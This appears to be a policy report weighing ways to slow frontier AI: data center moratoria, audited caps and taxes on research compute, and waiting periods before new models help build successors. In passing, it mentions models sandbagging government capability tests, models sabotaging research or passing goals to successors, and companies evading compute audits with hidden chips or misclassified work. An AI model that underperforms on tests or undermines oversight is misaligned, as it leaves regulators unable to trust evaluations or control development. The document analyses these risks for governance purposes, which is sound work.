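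Texas has far more at stake. On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott halted approvals until regulators had audited every data center that wanted to connect to the state's grid. Nobody knew how long the audit would take, according to ABC13 Houston's *Data center approvals in Texas halted until audits completed* (2026). KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) estimated that the order could delay about 300 large projects, though the order did not cover many others. In September, Abbott extended the pause to environmental permits (Cobler, 2026, *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*). Even so, regulators took 35 permitting actions in the weeks after he ordered the moratorium, according to findings by two advocacy groups, FracTracker and Public Citizen, that Baddour (2026) described in October in *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After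 Abbott's Pause, Report Finds*.

No other state had a full block by early September, according to Heatmap News' *These 5 States Are Primed for a Data Center Pause* (2026). At least fifteen had bills in progress, but few were likely to pass soon. New Hampshire's governor, Kelly Ayotte, wants a moratorium, but it would make little difference to AI companies because the state has almost no data centers.

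Towns and counties have been much more willing to act. Sanders's office counted more than 100 local moratoria by March. On November 3, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Opponents of data centers won 40 of them. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a new review requirement for certain large developments.

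Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, shows that 13 of the 41 ballot measures would have supported data centers and that voters defeated all 13, although CNBC describes all 41 as restrictions. Of the 27 restrictions that passed, 17 were full or partial bans and three were six-month moratoriums in Maine. Others required a public vote on large projects or changed zoning rules. Nine of the 41 measures were only advisory.

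Ohio alone had 21 data center measures. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reported that four Ohio towns banned data centers above 25 megawatts. That limit allows a small data center but rules out anything near the size of Colossus 2. However, a town can only block data centers on its own land, so a developer that loses one vote can try the next town.

### How much opponents have stopped

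Several groups count the projects that opponents stop, and their totals differ mainly because some include delays. Heatmap Pro, the data service of Heatmap News, counts only cancellations. Data Center Watch, a research project of the company 10a Labs, counts blocked and delayed projects together, and its *Q1 2026* reports almost four times as many as Heatmap Pro counted in the same months. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives Data Center Watch's total for the second quarter. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) gives Relae's count of cancellations for the third.

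| Who counted | Months of 2026 | What they counted | Projects | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap Pro | January to March | Canceled | At least 20 | $41.7 billion |
| Data Center Watch | January to March | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 | About $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | April to June | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Relae | July to September | Canceled | 16 | $64 billion |

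Relae's 16 cancellations were up from seven in the same quarter of 2025. Local governments formally refused seven of the 16 projects and ended four through zoning bans. Developers withdrew the other five.

The canceled projects that Heatmap Pro counted would have used at least 3.5 gigawatts, more than three times the power load of Colossus 2's computers. But developers are planning far more than they have canceled. Industrial Info Resources' *Data Centers Face 'Arc of Outrage,' But Consultant Has a Plan* counts 3,146 American projects, worth about $3 trillion, due to start construction between 2026 and 2030. The cancellations in the first and third quarters add up to $106 billion, or 3.5% of that $3 trillion. At the same rate for five years, they would reach more than a third of it. Both percentages are rough, because developers announce some projects they never build and will propose others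 not yet on the list.

These totals also include canceled capacity that developers went on to build elsewhere. Nobody seems to have published a count of that capacity, so the totals are an upper limit on what AI companies lost to cancellations. The delayed projects may still open.

### What slower growth would do to research

Local opposition has not visibly slowed the growth of compute so far, but it still could. Most of the chips in Epoch's estimate went into buildings that had their permits before the opposition became so strong, and many of the projects canceled in 2026 would have opened in 2027 or later.

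If opposition eventually cut the yearly growth of compute from 2.5-fold to 1.6-fold, compute would double every 18 months instead of every nine. The logarithmic growth rate would fall from 0.92 (ln 2.5) to 0.47 (ln 1.6), about 51% of its old value. Under the proportional rule of Whitfill and colleagues, AI progress would also slow to about half its normal speed.

To achieve this, opponents would have to block enough construction to cut the new capacity installed each year below planned levels by 36% after one year, 59% after two and 74% after three. These percentages are of worldwide capacity, so even the higher of the two estimates for American cancellations falls well short.

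Growth in total compute would also slow later than growth in new installations, because companies keep running the chips they already have. If additions had been growing 2.5-fold a year and slowed to 1.6-fold, total compute would still grow about 2.2-fold in the first year, 1.9-fold in the second and 1.7-fold in the third, assuming no chips wore out.

A frontier company can delay the effect of slower compute growth on its research for longer by moving chips from customers to research. If a company spends a third of its compute on research and its total compute grows 1.6-fold a year, it can still increase research compute 2.5-fold a year by raising the research share to 52% after one year and 81% after two. After about two and a half years, it would have no chips left to move and no customers. A real company would stop sooner, but it might do this for a year if it thought a rival was close.

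To see how much these lags matter, suppose progress continues at full speed for 18 months and then at 51% of that speed until the capability arrives.

| When the capability would otherwise arrive | Delay |
|---|---|
| In 12 months | None |
| In 24 months | 6 months |
| In 36 months | 17 months |
| In 60 months | 40 months |

Someone who expects dangerous AI within a year or two gains little from blocking data centers that would have opened in 2028. If dangerous AI is expected later, blocking them would delay it, but by less if automated research sped up progress without more chips.

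The federal bill would work faster because it would also stop unfinished sites. A company whose compute grows 2.5-fold a year has installed 60% of it in the past 12 months, so losing even one year of growth would be a serious setback. But the bill would let companies move existing chips from serving customers to research, and the company in the example could triple its research compute this way without installing any new chips.

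A shortage of compute raises its price, and a frontier company with rich investors can outbid a university, a small startup or a company that offers a free chatbot. Local limits on data centers are therefore likely to make AI services more expensive well before they slow frontier research.

### Where blocked projects go

Developers who meet local opposition may move only as far as a neighboring town or state. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* describes an xAI project that met opposition in Memphis, Tennessee, and moved across the state line to Mississippi. People in Memphis still breathed the same air but no longer had a say in the project. AI Now argues that only a federal moratorium can prevent this, because developers respond to local bans by looking for nearby places with weaker rules.

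A developer that moves a project may need new land, permits and a new grid connection, which can take years, but one that has already applied in several places may lose very little time. Only two states have full blocks, so most developers can still build elsewhere in the country. Moving within the country also does not stop the company from using the finished data center for research.

Companies can also build abroad. The Gulf states have cheap energy, a lot of money to invest and governments that can approve a site without asking voters. In May 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced a one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi. The site shows that American companies have an alternative to building at home, but it is weaker evidence that local bans drive them abroad, because the announcement came before the strongest opposition in the United States. Researchers in San Francisco can run experiments on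 chips in Abu Dhabi, so an American company can stay at the frontier after moving its data centers overseas. However, American export licenses limit how many advanced chips can go there.

A federal moratorium without an export ban would give companies a strong reason to move abroad. The export clause in the Sanders bill is meant to prevent this, and it makes the bill a much more serious restraint on American companies than any local ban. The bill would not stop Chinese developers from using Chinese chips.

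### Whether safety advocates should join local opponents

Few people want to slow AI for safety reasons, but opposition to data centers is a mass movement. Data Center Watch found active opposition groups in 49 states, and the number of groups more than doubled in the first quarter of 2026. In a Bowling Green State University poll that Trapnell cites, 71% of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on new data centers. The movement crosses party lines and includes Republicans Abbott and Ayotte and Democrat Hochul. Safety advocates have found it hard to win such broad support for rules on AI models.

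Some members of Congress already share the concerns of both local opponents of data centers and AI safety advocates. The Sanders bill cites warnings about human extinction alongside its rules on electricity bills. Hawley has investigated OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and sponsored a bill to protect households from the cost of data centers. By supporting local opponents, safety advocates could gain votes for requiring federal approval of AI models, which matters more to them than where data centers are built.

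An alliance between safety advocates and local opponents could also end once developers meet the local demands. Many residents would accept a data center that paid its own way, used little water and made no noise. Hawley's bill would require data centers to have their own power source, and in March seven large companies promised Trump that they would build or buy the power generation they needed. If these measures satisfied the public, safety advocates would lose their allies while AI development continued at the same speed. Developers with their own power plants would depend less on utilities, so they would be harder to slow down later.

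Some local rules could make other restraints harder to enforce. A ban on sites above 25 megawatts encourages developers to build several smaller ones. Inspectors would then have more places to visit, and each site could hold more than 12,000 advanced chips, enough for useful experiments. Pushing data centers abroad would make inspection harder still. Safety advocates might also lose the support of company heads who favor slowing down together but are spending heavily on new data centers.

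The alliance makes most sense for someone who thinks dangerous AI is at least three or four years away, because fewer data centers wouldn't cause much delay before then. Someone who expects it sooner would join for the votes, and should care most that any compromise keeps the requirement for AI models to be approved. Congress could easily drop that requirement and pass only the protections for electricity customers, which have more support in both parties.

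## Caps on the computing power companies may spend on AI research

A company that can't get new data centers can still move its existing chips from serving customers to research. A cap on research compute would prevent that. The company could keep and buy as many chips as it liked, but could use only a limited share of them to make its models more capable.

For most of 2026, people who wanted to slow frontier AI rarely explained how to do it. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) pointed out that endorsing the general idea is easy, but every actual mechanism has flaws that its supporters must defend. A day earlier, on November 17, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) had proposed a detailed plan in which companies would disclose how they use their compute, let outsiders verify the figures, and then shift compute away from research that makes models more capable.

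### From workload logs to a cap

Each company would start by logging every job its chips run. An entry would record the type of chip, the hours used and who started the job. For research jobs, it would also identify the code and data. If an AI agent started the job, or the job started other agents, the log would link the job to those agents so that an auditor could trace a chain of automated research. For jobs that run a finished model, the log would record the model, how much text it processed and whether its output went into training.

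AI systems and human reviewers would then classify the jobs. Dean and Larsen count a job as capability research if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. Such research includes experiments on algorithms and data, preparing training data, training stronger models, and running AI agents that help with any of these. Companies would report idle chips separately.

Every two weeks, the company would publish the share of compute that went to each use, along with its method, its estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects that it had classified as something other than capability research, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they used. If 10% of the compute in that category really went to capability research, a sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including at least one misclassified project.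 If the figure were 2%, the chance would be 45% in one report but close to certain over a year of reports. Someone would still have to recognize the project from the company's description.

An independent auditor would verify each report. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) says auditors have to check that the compute they can see is used as the company claims, and that the company has no compute they can't see. They would need extensive access, which at least one company has started to provide. Amodei says that embedded evaluators have begun working with Anthropic, and that a White House accord recommends similar steps across the industry.

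Once outsiders trust the figures, a company can promise to stay under a cap, or a government can impose one. Public reports would help with voluntary caps because they would let a company check whether its rivals had slowed down, if it was willing to do so only when they did.

Lifland thinks other restraints need the same reports. A company could evade a ban on large training runs, for example, by training on chips that nobody monitors. He also argues that delaying training runs achieves much less than slowing the research behind them, because companies would keep developing better algorithms for the next model and China might steal those algorithms in the meantime.

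### Where the freed compute goes

Dean and Larsen illustrate the plan with an invented company that spends 64% of its compute on capability research before pacing and 19% after.

| Use of compute | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% | −45 |
| Serving customers, where the results also feed training | 2% | 1% | −1 |
| Other service to customers | 19% | 51% | +32 |
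| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% | +7 |
| Research that doesn't improve capabilities | 4% | 11% | +7 |
| Idle | 7% | 7% | 0 |

Capability research, including customer service that feeds training, falls from 66% of the company's compute before the cap to 20% after. About 70% of the freed compute goes to customers. The rest is split equally between misuse checks and research that doesn't improve capabilities, such as some safety research. This split is close to how the company already divided compute among its other work, but a regulator could require a different one.

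A company under a cap could move chips from running experiments to serving customers. Customers would get faster or cheaper service, and the company would earn revenue from those chips, which makes a cap easier for companies to accept than a limit on buying chips. However, the company could move the chips back to research as soon as the cap ended.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) considers taking compute for safety research from customers instead. In its economic model, a regulator tries to reduce the chance of a catastrophe without reducing service to customers too much or delaying any capability for too long. Moving compute from customers to safety research early cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is smaller. The best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research lowers the chance by less than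 one more percentage point.

If the model is right, a company could greatly reduce the risk by doing more safety research, without slowing down. But the regulator in Gan's model cannot delay capabilities for long, so the result provides little evidence about a long slowdown. The result also depends on how much safety knowledge extra compute can produce. Someone who thinks alignment research needs years of calendar time would expect less from Gan's approach and more from delay.

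### The estimate of one year

Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate on the AI Futures Project's blog that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", the rapid phase of automated AI research, by a year. Their example uses a looser cap of 20%.

The formula relating compute to research speed gives a rough check on the estimate. Going from 66% to 15% cuts research compute by a factor of 4.4, which slows progress about 1.9 times if people do all the research and 4.4 times if AI does it all. The AI Futures Project's median date for AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything is July 2027, six months after the cap would start. To delay that by a year, the cap would have to stretch six months of progress to eighteen, a threefold slowdown, which is between the two figures. The estimate is therefore plausible if the project's forecast is right and every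 company near the frontier obeys the cap from the start.

The forecast is much less certain than the arithmetic. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), a model derived from the project's own, puts the arrival of AI that outperforms top experts in February 2029. The main difference from the project's model is its assumption that AI is slow to learn to judge whether a result that looks good on a test has practical value. If this judgment improves as quickly as AI's other research skills, the date moves to June 2027.

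With the later date, a cap would have much longer to work. If it slowed progress by a factor of 1.9 to 3, a capability 25 months away would arrive roughly two to four years late. But the cap would have to stay in force until 2031 or later, and an American cap would be unlikely to last that long if China did not adopt one too.

Larsen and Dean think a year is most likely not enough to prevent an AI takeover. They would use the year to set up a more durable system, such as the AI Futures Project's plan for an international slowdown or MIRI's draft agreement. They say they published quickly because the matter was urgent, and that they are not very confident in any particular detail.

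### Minimum shares for customers and safety

In August, Lifland, Dean, Larsen and colleagues proposed minimum shares instead of a cap. Companies would have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, which would leave at most 5% for making models more capable.

Auditors would not have to decide whether the safety research was really about safety. Companies would publish the results and most of the code, so a company that used this compute to improve its models would pay for the work and share the benefits with its competitors. Companies could keep some code secret, such as code that revealed how their models are built, and researchers could ask the auditors for further exceptions.

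Publication may also make safety research less useful, because researchers who don't want to reveal a company's best models and algorithms may avoid testing their ideas on them. Lifland and colleagues would therefore start with a minimum of about 5%, low enough to do little harm even if companies used it all for capabilities. They would raise it to 25% once the arrangement was producing safety research without too much capability progress. A gradual increase would also give companies time to find useful work for the compute. The invented company in the November plan would have to spend six times as much on safety as it now spends on all research that doesn't improve capabilities.

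Lifland and colleagues simulated the proposal on the assumption that published safety research would advance capabilities as much as spending another 5% of compute on capability research. This makes the effective share 10%, somewhat stricter than the 15% cap. They also assumed that the minimums would start only when AI could fully automate software engineering.

The November plan relies on auditors to classify research, not on companies to publish it. Companies can keep their safety research secret from both Chinese developers and domestic rivals, but auditors have to make many more hard judgments.

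### What auditors would find difficult

The line between safety and capability research is often unclear. For example, a method that makes a model follow complicated instructions more reliably makes it less likely to do something its user didn't want, but also makes it a better research assistant. Dean and Larsen would count work on such a method as capability research because it has some effect on capabilities. Their strict rule makes it harder to disguise capability research as safety research, but it also puts some valuable safety work under the cap. They admit they can't define the boundary precisely, but they think its exact position matters little as long as companies can't use the compute outside the cap to make large capability gains.

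Companies also use many types of chips, including several generations from Nvidia and others designed by Google and Amazon. To calculate research's share of the total, auditors must convert them into a common unit, such as the equivalent number of H100s. An error in the conversion can weaken the cap. Suppose a new chip does the work of four H100s but officially counts as three. If a company does all its research on the new chips and everything else on older ones, it can report a research share of 15% when the true share is 19%. Dean and Larsen propose that companies publish their conversion figures so that outsiders can challenge them.

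A company's research may also use compute the company doesn't own, if it rents chips or pays for research done by another company's models. Dean and Larsen are especially worried about outside compute and misclassified research because a company could benefit from both without telling an outright lie. They would have each report state explicitly that the company was doing neither. IFP recommends that the Commerce Department track who buys American chips and that intelligence agencies develop their own ways to monitor AI compute. Both would help auditors find chips that a company had left out of its reports.

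Privacy limits what auditors can check. Some customers pay for a service in which the AI company keeps no record of their conversations, so the log shows how much text a model processed but not the text itself. An auditor can't read those conversations to find out whether a supposed customer was really doing research for the company.

Even when the records exist, there may be too many to read. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and about 1.2 million pieces of files from their message board. METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to analyze this material, and its staff still doubted that the models were reporting accurately. A frontier company produces far more material than this every two weeks. An auditor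 of compute could read a small sample and rely on totals for the rest, but would probably need AI to classify the jobs, quite possibly AI made by the company under audit.

Finally, executives may lie, or employees may hide research from them. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies first include the reports in the safety frameworks they publish under SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, and then move them to documents where false statements carry serious penalties, such as financial disclosures. Chief executives and directors who could be punished for a false report would have good reason to investigate their own companies.

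### How accurate the audits could be

Dean and Larsen think the basic method is too weak to enforce a slowdown, because a real cap would give companies a strong incentive to cheat. They argue that more robust auditing could limit the error to about 6% even then. This figure depends on auditors having evidence beyond a company's own logs, and it comes from an analysis of possible ways to cheat, not from a trial.

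If the error is six percentage points of a company's total compute, a company that reports 15% might be using 21%. The cap would still slow progress considerably, by a factor of 3.1 instead of 4.4 for fully automated research and 1.7 instead of 1.9 for fully human research. The same error matters more under the August minimums, which leave only 5% for capability research, because it could more than double that share.

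MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a more demanding method. Taps on a data center's network record the traffic between its chips, and a secure computer system repeats some of the calculations to check that they match what the company reported. The system gives the inspectors only a report in an agreed format. Neither side has to trust the other's digital equipment.

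A method like this could work between the United States and China, where each country's inspectors would have little reason to trust the other country's logs. For an American cap, Lifland and colleagues think that auditors inside the companies and the threat of government penalties should be enough.

### Whether companies could progress anyway

A capped company would have a strong incentive to get more out of each experiment. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated how much compute it took to develop each of 36 improvements to training methods used in Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. He doubts that compute caps alone would hold back such discoveries enough. But among the improvements that took significant resources, the compute required doubled each year, so a cap might still block those that need the most.

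A cap that limits research to a percentage of a company's computing power would not block today's experiments for long. If the company's total compute grows 2.5-fold a year, 15% of it will equal the company's present research compute after about 19 months. The company could then run any experiment it can run today, though it would still be far behind where it would have been without the cap.

Barnett's evidence also comes from a time when people did nearly all the research. Automated researchers run on computing power, so they would have to share the capped 15% with experiments.

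Another objection is that any particular percentage is arbitrary. Epoch AI notes that some uses of compute improve models much more than others. Training a model to reason step by step, for example, often improves it more per unit of compute than other work done after the main training run. A company under a cap would give up its least productive research first, so cutting research compute by three quarters would remove less than three quarters of its value. Lifland and colleagues propose that the government regularly measure models' capabilities and change the required shares if progress is too fast or too slow. Companies might make their models perform badly on the tests, but the government could check for this by training a model further on the tested tasks to see what it can do.

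A cap set at a constant percentage also adds much of its delay too early. Suppose that without a cap, full automation of AI research is eight months away and superhuman AI would follow four months later. If the cap slows everything threefold, it adds 16 months before full automation and only eight after, when the models are more dangerous and can help more with safety research. A cap that became stricter as models improved would put more of the delay after full automation.

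Amodei would prefer to block models that reach certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety and security. In August, Lifland and colleagues also thought rules based directly on risk would be ideal if governments could carry them out well. But Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody yet knows how to show convincingly that a dangerously capable model is safe. Under pressure to keep going, auditors would probably approve models on weak evidence. He adds that a company can do harm before it releases or even trains a dangerous model, for instance if someone steals its algorithms. A percentage cap is crude, but it requires fewer judgments of this kind, and a government can't easily use it to punish one company while sparing another.

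Serving customers can also help a company's research, because customers' conversations become training data. Dean and Larsen therefore count compute as capability research if its results feed into training. The August proposal would ban companies from training on customer data or buying data produced by other AI systems.

### Companies outside the cap

A government might apply the cap only to the largest companies, to spare startups the cost of audits. A startup that used 66% of its compute for research would need about 23% as much total compute as a frontier company to match the frontier company's capped research. A threshold well below that size would exempt most startups without letting an exempt company do more research than a capped one. The government would have to revise the threshold as companies grew, and prevent a large company from funding a group of small ones to do its research.

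Chinese companies are a more serious problem. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China and concludes that it probably has room to slow down. If American companies spent 15% of their compute on capability research and Chinese companies spent 66%, the Americans would still have about twice as much research compute. But the American total is divided among several competing companies. A company with a third of it would have less research compute than China could assemble by combining its companies' efforts, a possibility Parrack also considers.

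When China would catch up may matter more than these totals. Suppose American progress falls to a third of its normal speed while China's continues unchanged. If the American lead is four to eight months, China would catch up in six to twelve months. If China would need a year to catch up even if American progress stopped, as Lifland and colleagues expect, it would catch up in 18 months. Under the AI Futures Project's forecast, American companies would also reach the delayed capability in 18 months. An American cap could therefore delay that capability worldwide by the full year only if the longer estimate of the American lead is right.

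### A progressive tax on research compute

A government could also tax research compute. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* proposes a tax that rises with the amount a company uses, and a hard cap on that amount. The tax is meant for problems that grow gradually with AI's abilities, such as social changes that people need time to adapt to. The cap is for dangers that could appear suddenly, such as misaligned models.

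Suppose a company spends $50 billion a year on compute. The government doesn't tax the first 5% that goes to capability research, taxes the next 5% at half its cost and the next 5% at twice its cost, and forbids the company from using more than 15% for this research. A company that used the full 15% would owe $6.25 billion in tax. Its last $2.5 billion of research compute would cost $7.5 billion including tax, so it would buy that compute only for research it expected to be worth at least three times the ordinary price.

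Unlike a cap, the tax would let a company with unusually promising research do more of it than other companies. The government could also raise the rates gradually as models became more dangerous, which would avoid the sudden stop and restart of a fixed pause. But nobody knows how much a given rate would slow research. A company that thought it was about to build superintelligence might pay almost any amount, so the tax would be least reliable when the danger was greatest. This is the main reason to also keep a hard cap on the computing power a company can use for research, whatever it is willing to pay.

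The tax would need the same logs, classifications and audits as a cap, because a company could save money by reporting research as something else. Companies might be less tempted to cheat on a tax than on a cap, because cheating would only save them the tax rather than let them do research they otherwise couldn't. The proposal would also limit the size of individual training runs, in case companies evade the other rules. A company might hide many small experiments, but the large run needed to turn their results into a new frontier model would be harder to hide.

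## Waiting periods before a new model may help build the next one

A government could limit which models help with AI research instead of limiting the compute that goes into it. A waiting period would bar a company from using a new model in research toward its successor until some weeks or months after training ends.

### The loop from one model to the next

AI companies use their own models to write research code, run experiments and look for better algorithms. A stronger model speeds up this research, so the next model arrives sooner and speeds it up again.

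In a passage that Häggström quotes, Amodei describes recursive self-improvement as a spectrum. One end is routine work that companies have given to models for years, such as making calculations on chips more efficient. The other end is a future model that builds its successor without human intervention or understanding, and whose successor does the same. He says no model can do this yet but one may soon, and it would be dangerous for any company to let it happen. He would use a waiting period to draw a line somewhere between the two ends.

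### What Amodei proposed and what Anthropic has done

Amodei's November essay proposes a legal waiting period of "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially. During that time, nobody could use a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future frontier models. Under this wording, the company could still test or sell the model. Amodei compares the wait to "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop" (quoted in Gould and Bostock, 2026, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*; ASI stands for artificial superintelligence).

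Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a shorter wait as an experiment. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to make future models more capable. It may lengthen the period over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

The company also postponed pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the main reasons were to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei says that no security incident prompted the decision. The delay let Anthropic move staff to security work, who found and fixed more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. If Anthropic isn't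 satisfied with its progress by January, it will wait longer.

### How the delay adds up over three generations

An invented timeline shows how much a waiting period slows the loop. Suppose a company has just finished Model A. The research for each successor would take 180 days with only the model before A to help. Compared with that pace, research is 1.5 times as fast with Model A, and will be twice as fast with Model B and three times as fast with Model C. If the company uses each model as soon as it is finished, B arrives on day 120, C on day 210 and D on day 270.

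With a 60-day wait before each new model can help, the company spends the first 60 days working at the old speed and finishes a third of the research for B. With A's help, that work would have taken 40 days, so B arrives 20 days late, on day 140. The wait after B adds another 15 days of delay, and the wait after C adds 20. The three waits total 180 days, but D arrives only 55 days late, on day 325.

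In general, a wait of *w* days costs

w × (1 − v_old/v_new)

days, where v_old and v_new are the speeds of research with the old model and the new one. The formula holds as long as the wait ends before the next model arrives. If the new model makes research only a tenth faster than the old one did, a 60-day wait costs about five days. If it doubles the speed, the wait costs 30.

### Estimates of the delay

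Two groups have estimated the effects of Amodei's proposal and Anthropic's shorter wait. In the table, the delays to automation are the median estimates Lifland gives for the AI Futures Project, and the delays to superintelligence come from Gould and Bostock.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
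| Wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |
| Wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |

The delay is longer for the later milestones because every new model adds another waiting period. It is still short because, as Gould and Bostock explain, research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

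Both sets of figures come from the AI Futures Project's takeoff model, so they don't independently confirm each other. If that model exaggerates how much each new AI speeds up research, both sets are too high. There is some reason to suspect it does. If Tadepalli is right that AI caused less than half of Anthropic's recent acceleration, old and new AIs differ less in how much they help research, and a waiting period delays it less.

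Lifland also generously assumes that the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. Amodei's version covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company that improved its models in many small steps might avoid some of the waits.

Lifland estimates that the six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the later training run can use better algorithms. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He is referring to Anthropic's competitive position, which the delay can hurt a lot even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost on schedule. The security work may be the more important gain, since a thief who copied the weights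 could ignore any waiting period.

### Writing the rule

A legal waiting period needs a clear starting point, but companies train models continuously. They save many snapshots, called checkpoints, during training and may use one internally long before they announce a finished product. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that the company send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the checkpoint's exact weights. The wait would begin when the auditor received the hash, and until it ended, the company could use that checkpoint only for safety testing. This is stricter than Amodei's version, which lets a company use a new model for anything except improving future ones.

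The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because more capable models can have problems that take longer to find, such as those that appear only when many agents work together. The rule would apply to a model once any of its checkpoints was substantially more capable than the last model to complete a wait. Small improvements would add up, so a company could not use them to avoid the rule. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early, for example to counter a model that was already causing damage.

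The company could keep training during the wait. annawang considered blocking that too, but thought it would encourage companies to submit fewer checkpoints for testing. They would also keep improving their algorithms while they waited, and could catch up afterwards.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel supports a 60-day wait but would start it only when the public gets the model, according to AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*. Patel argues that using a powerful model to build its successor is riskier than letting customers use it, so a company that doesn't trust its safeguards enough for a public release shouldn't use the model for research either. His rule would also remove a reason for secrecy, because a company that kept its best model to itself could never use it to build the next one. But it would push companies to release models sooner, which would give Chinese developers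 more to distill.

A rule also has to cover people outside the company. Anthropic's promise binds only Anthropic, so if the company sold a new model during the 14 days, a rival could use it for research before Anthropic did. Under the law Amodei proposes, the rival would have to wait as well.

### Longer lags and capability freezes

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues suggested a much longer lag, under which companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. An alternative is a freeze, which would bar any model above a fixed level of capability from AI research, however old the model is. The strictest version would ban the use of AI in this research altogether.

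The table shows how these rules apply to the invented company if the model before A is already nine months old and the freeze is set at that model's level.

| Rule | Model B arrives | Model C arrives | Model D arrives | Delay to Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Day 120 | Day 210 | Day 270 | None |
| 14-day wait | Day 125 | Day 218 | Day 283 | 13 days |
| 60-day wait | Day 140 | Day 245 | Day 325 | 55 days |
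| 90-day wait | Day 150 | Day 263 | Day 353 | 83 days |
| Nine-month lag | Day 180 | Day 330 | Day 450 | 180 days |
| Freeze | Day 180 | Day 360 | Day 540 | 270 days |

With a nine-month lag, the company is still using Model A when it finishes Model D. With a freeze, each generation takes 180 days for as long as the rule lasts, while generations would otherwise keep getting shorter, so the delay keeps growing after Model D.

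The more AI would otherwise speed up its own development, the more these rules slow that development. Lifland and colleagues see this as a political advantage, because someone who doubts that recursive self-improvement will be rapid should expect the rules to slow development very little. They also value the effect on safety, because a model capable of sabotaging research or passing its own goals to its successor would have to wait for the opportunity.

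The drawback is competition from China. A 60-day wait would probably be shorter than an American lead of four to eight months, but a freeze could easily last longer than that. Lifland and colleagues think the United States could maintain a freeze alone only if the permitted level was fairly high, which would make the freeze less useful.

### Waiting periods compared with research caps

A cap on research compute slows a company from the first day because it takes chips away from experiments. A short wait has no effect until a new model arrives, and then it slows the company only to the extent that the new model is better at research than the old one. The AI Futures Project's estimates reflect this difference. It expects a 15% cap to cause a year's delay, several times what a 60- to 90-day wait would add to the time needed to fully automate AI research.

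However, a lag avoids a weakness of a constant cap, which adds much of its delay too early. Lifland and colleagues expect a nine-month lag to allow faster progress at low levels of capability, and slower progress at high levels, than reserving minimum shares of compute for customers and safety would.

A waiting period and a cap need much of the same auditing. Dean and Larsen propose keeping logs for a cap, and auditors could search them for research jobs started by a model still in its waiting period. They would also have to decide which uses count as research. An engineer who asks a new model to fix a bug in training code is using it for research, but the company gets the same fix if a safety tester gives the model that bug to measure its ability. Lifland and colleagues would like to exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if companies exploited them.

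Lifland sees unmonitored chips as a way around almost any restraint. They might be a bigger problem for a waiting period than for a cap, because a finished model needs few chips to run. The company could use a small hidden cluster to get the new model's advice on important decisions, though it would need far more chips to run thousands of AI researchers.

In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), Lifland and Dean, writing as elifland and romeo, judge caps to be about as good as lags and freezes or slightly better, though they say they may well change their minds. Leaving politics aside, they would combine the two, using the cap to slow research immediately and the lag or freeze for its long-term benefits. They think the difference is small enough that advocates should push for whichever is clearly more feasible.

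### Whether 14 days is worth having

Häggström finds Anthropic's offer so inadequate that it leaves him nearly speechless. He compares AI development to driving in fog, and now thinks the plan is like slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 85 rather than to 50. He supposes that six more generations of Claude will pass before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI from taking control. Six waits of 14 days would delay that point by 84 days if research made no progress during the waits, an assumption he admits is optimistic. Gould and Bostock's estimate is 37 days, less than half as long.

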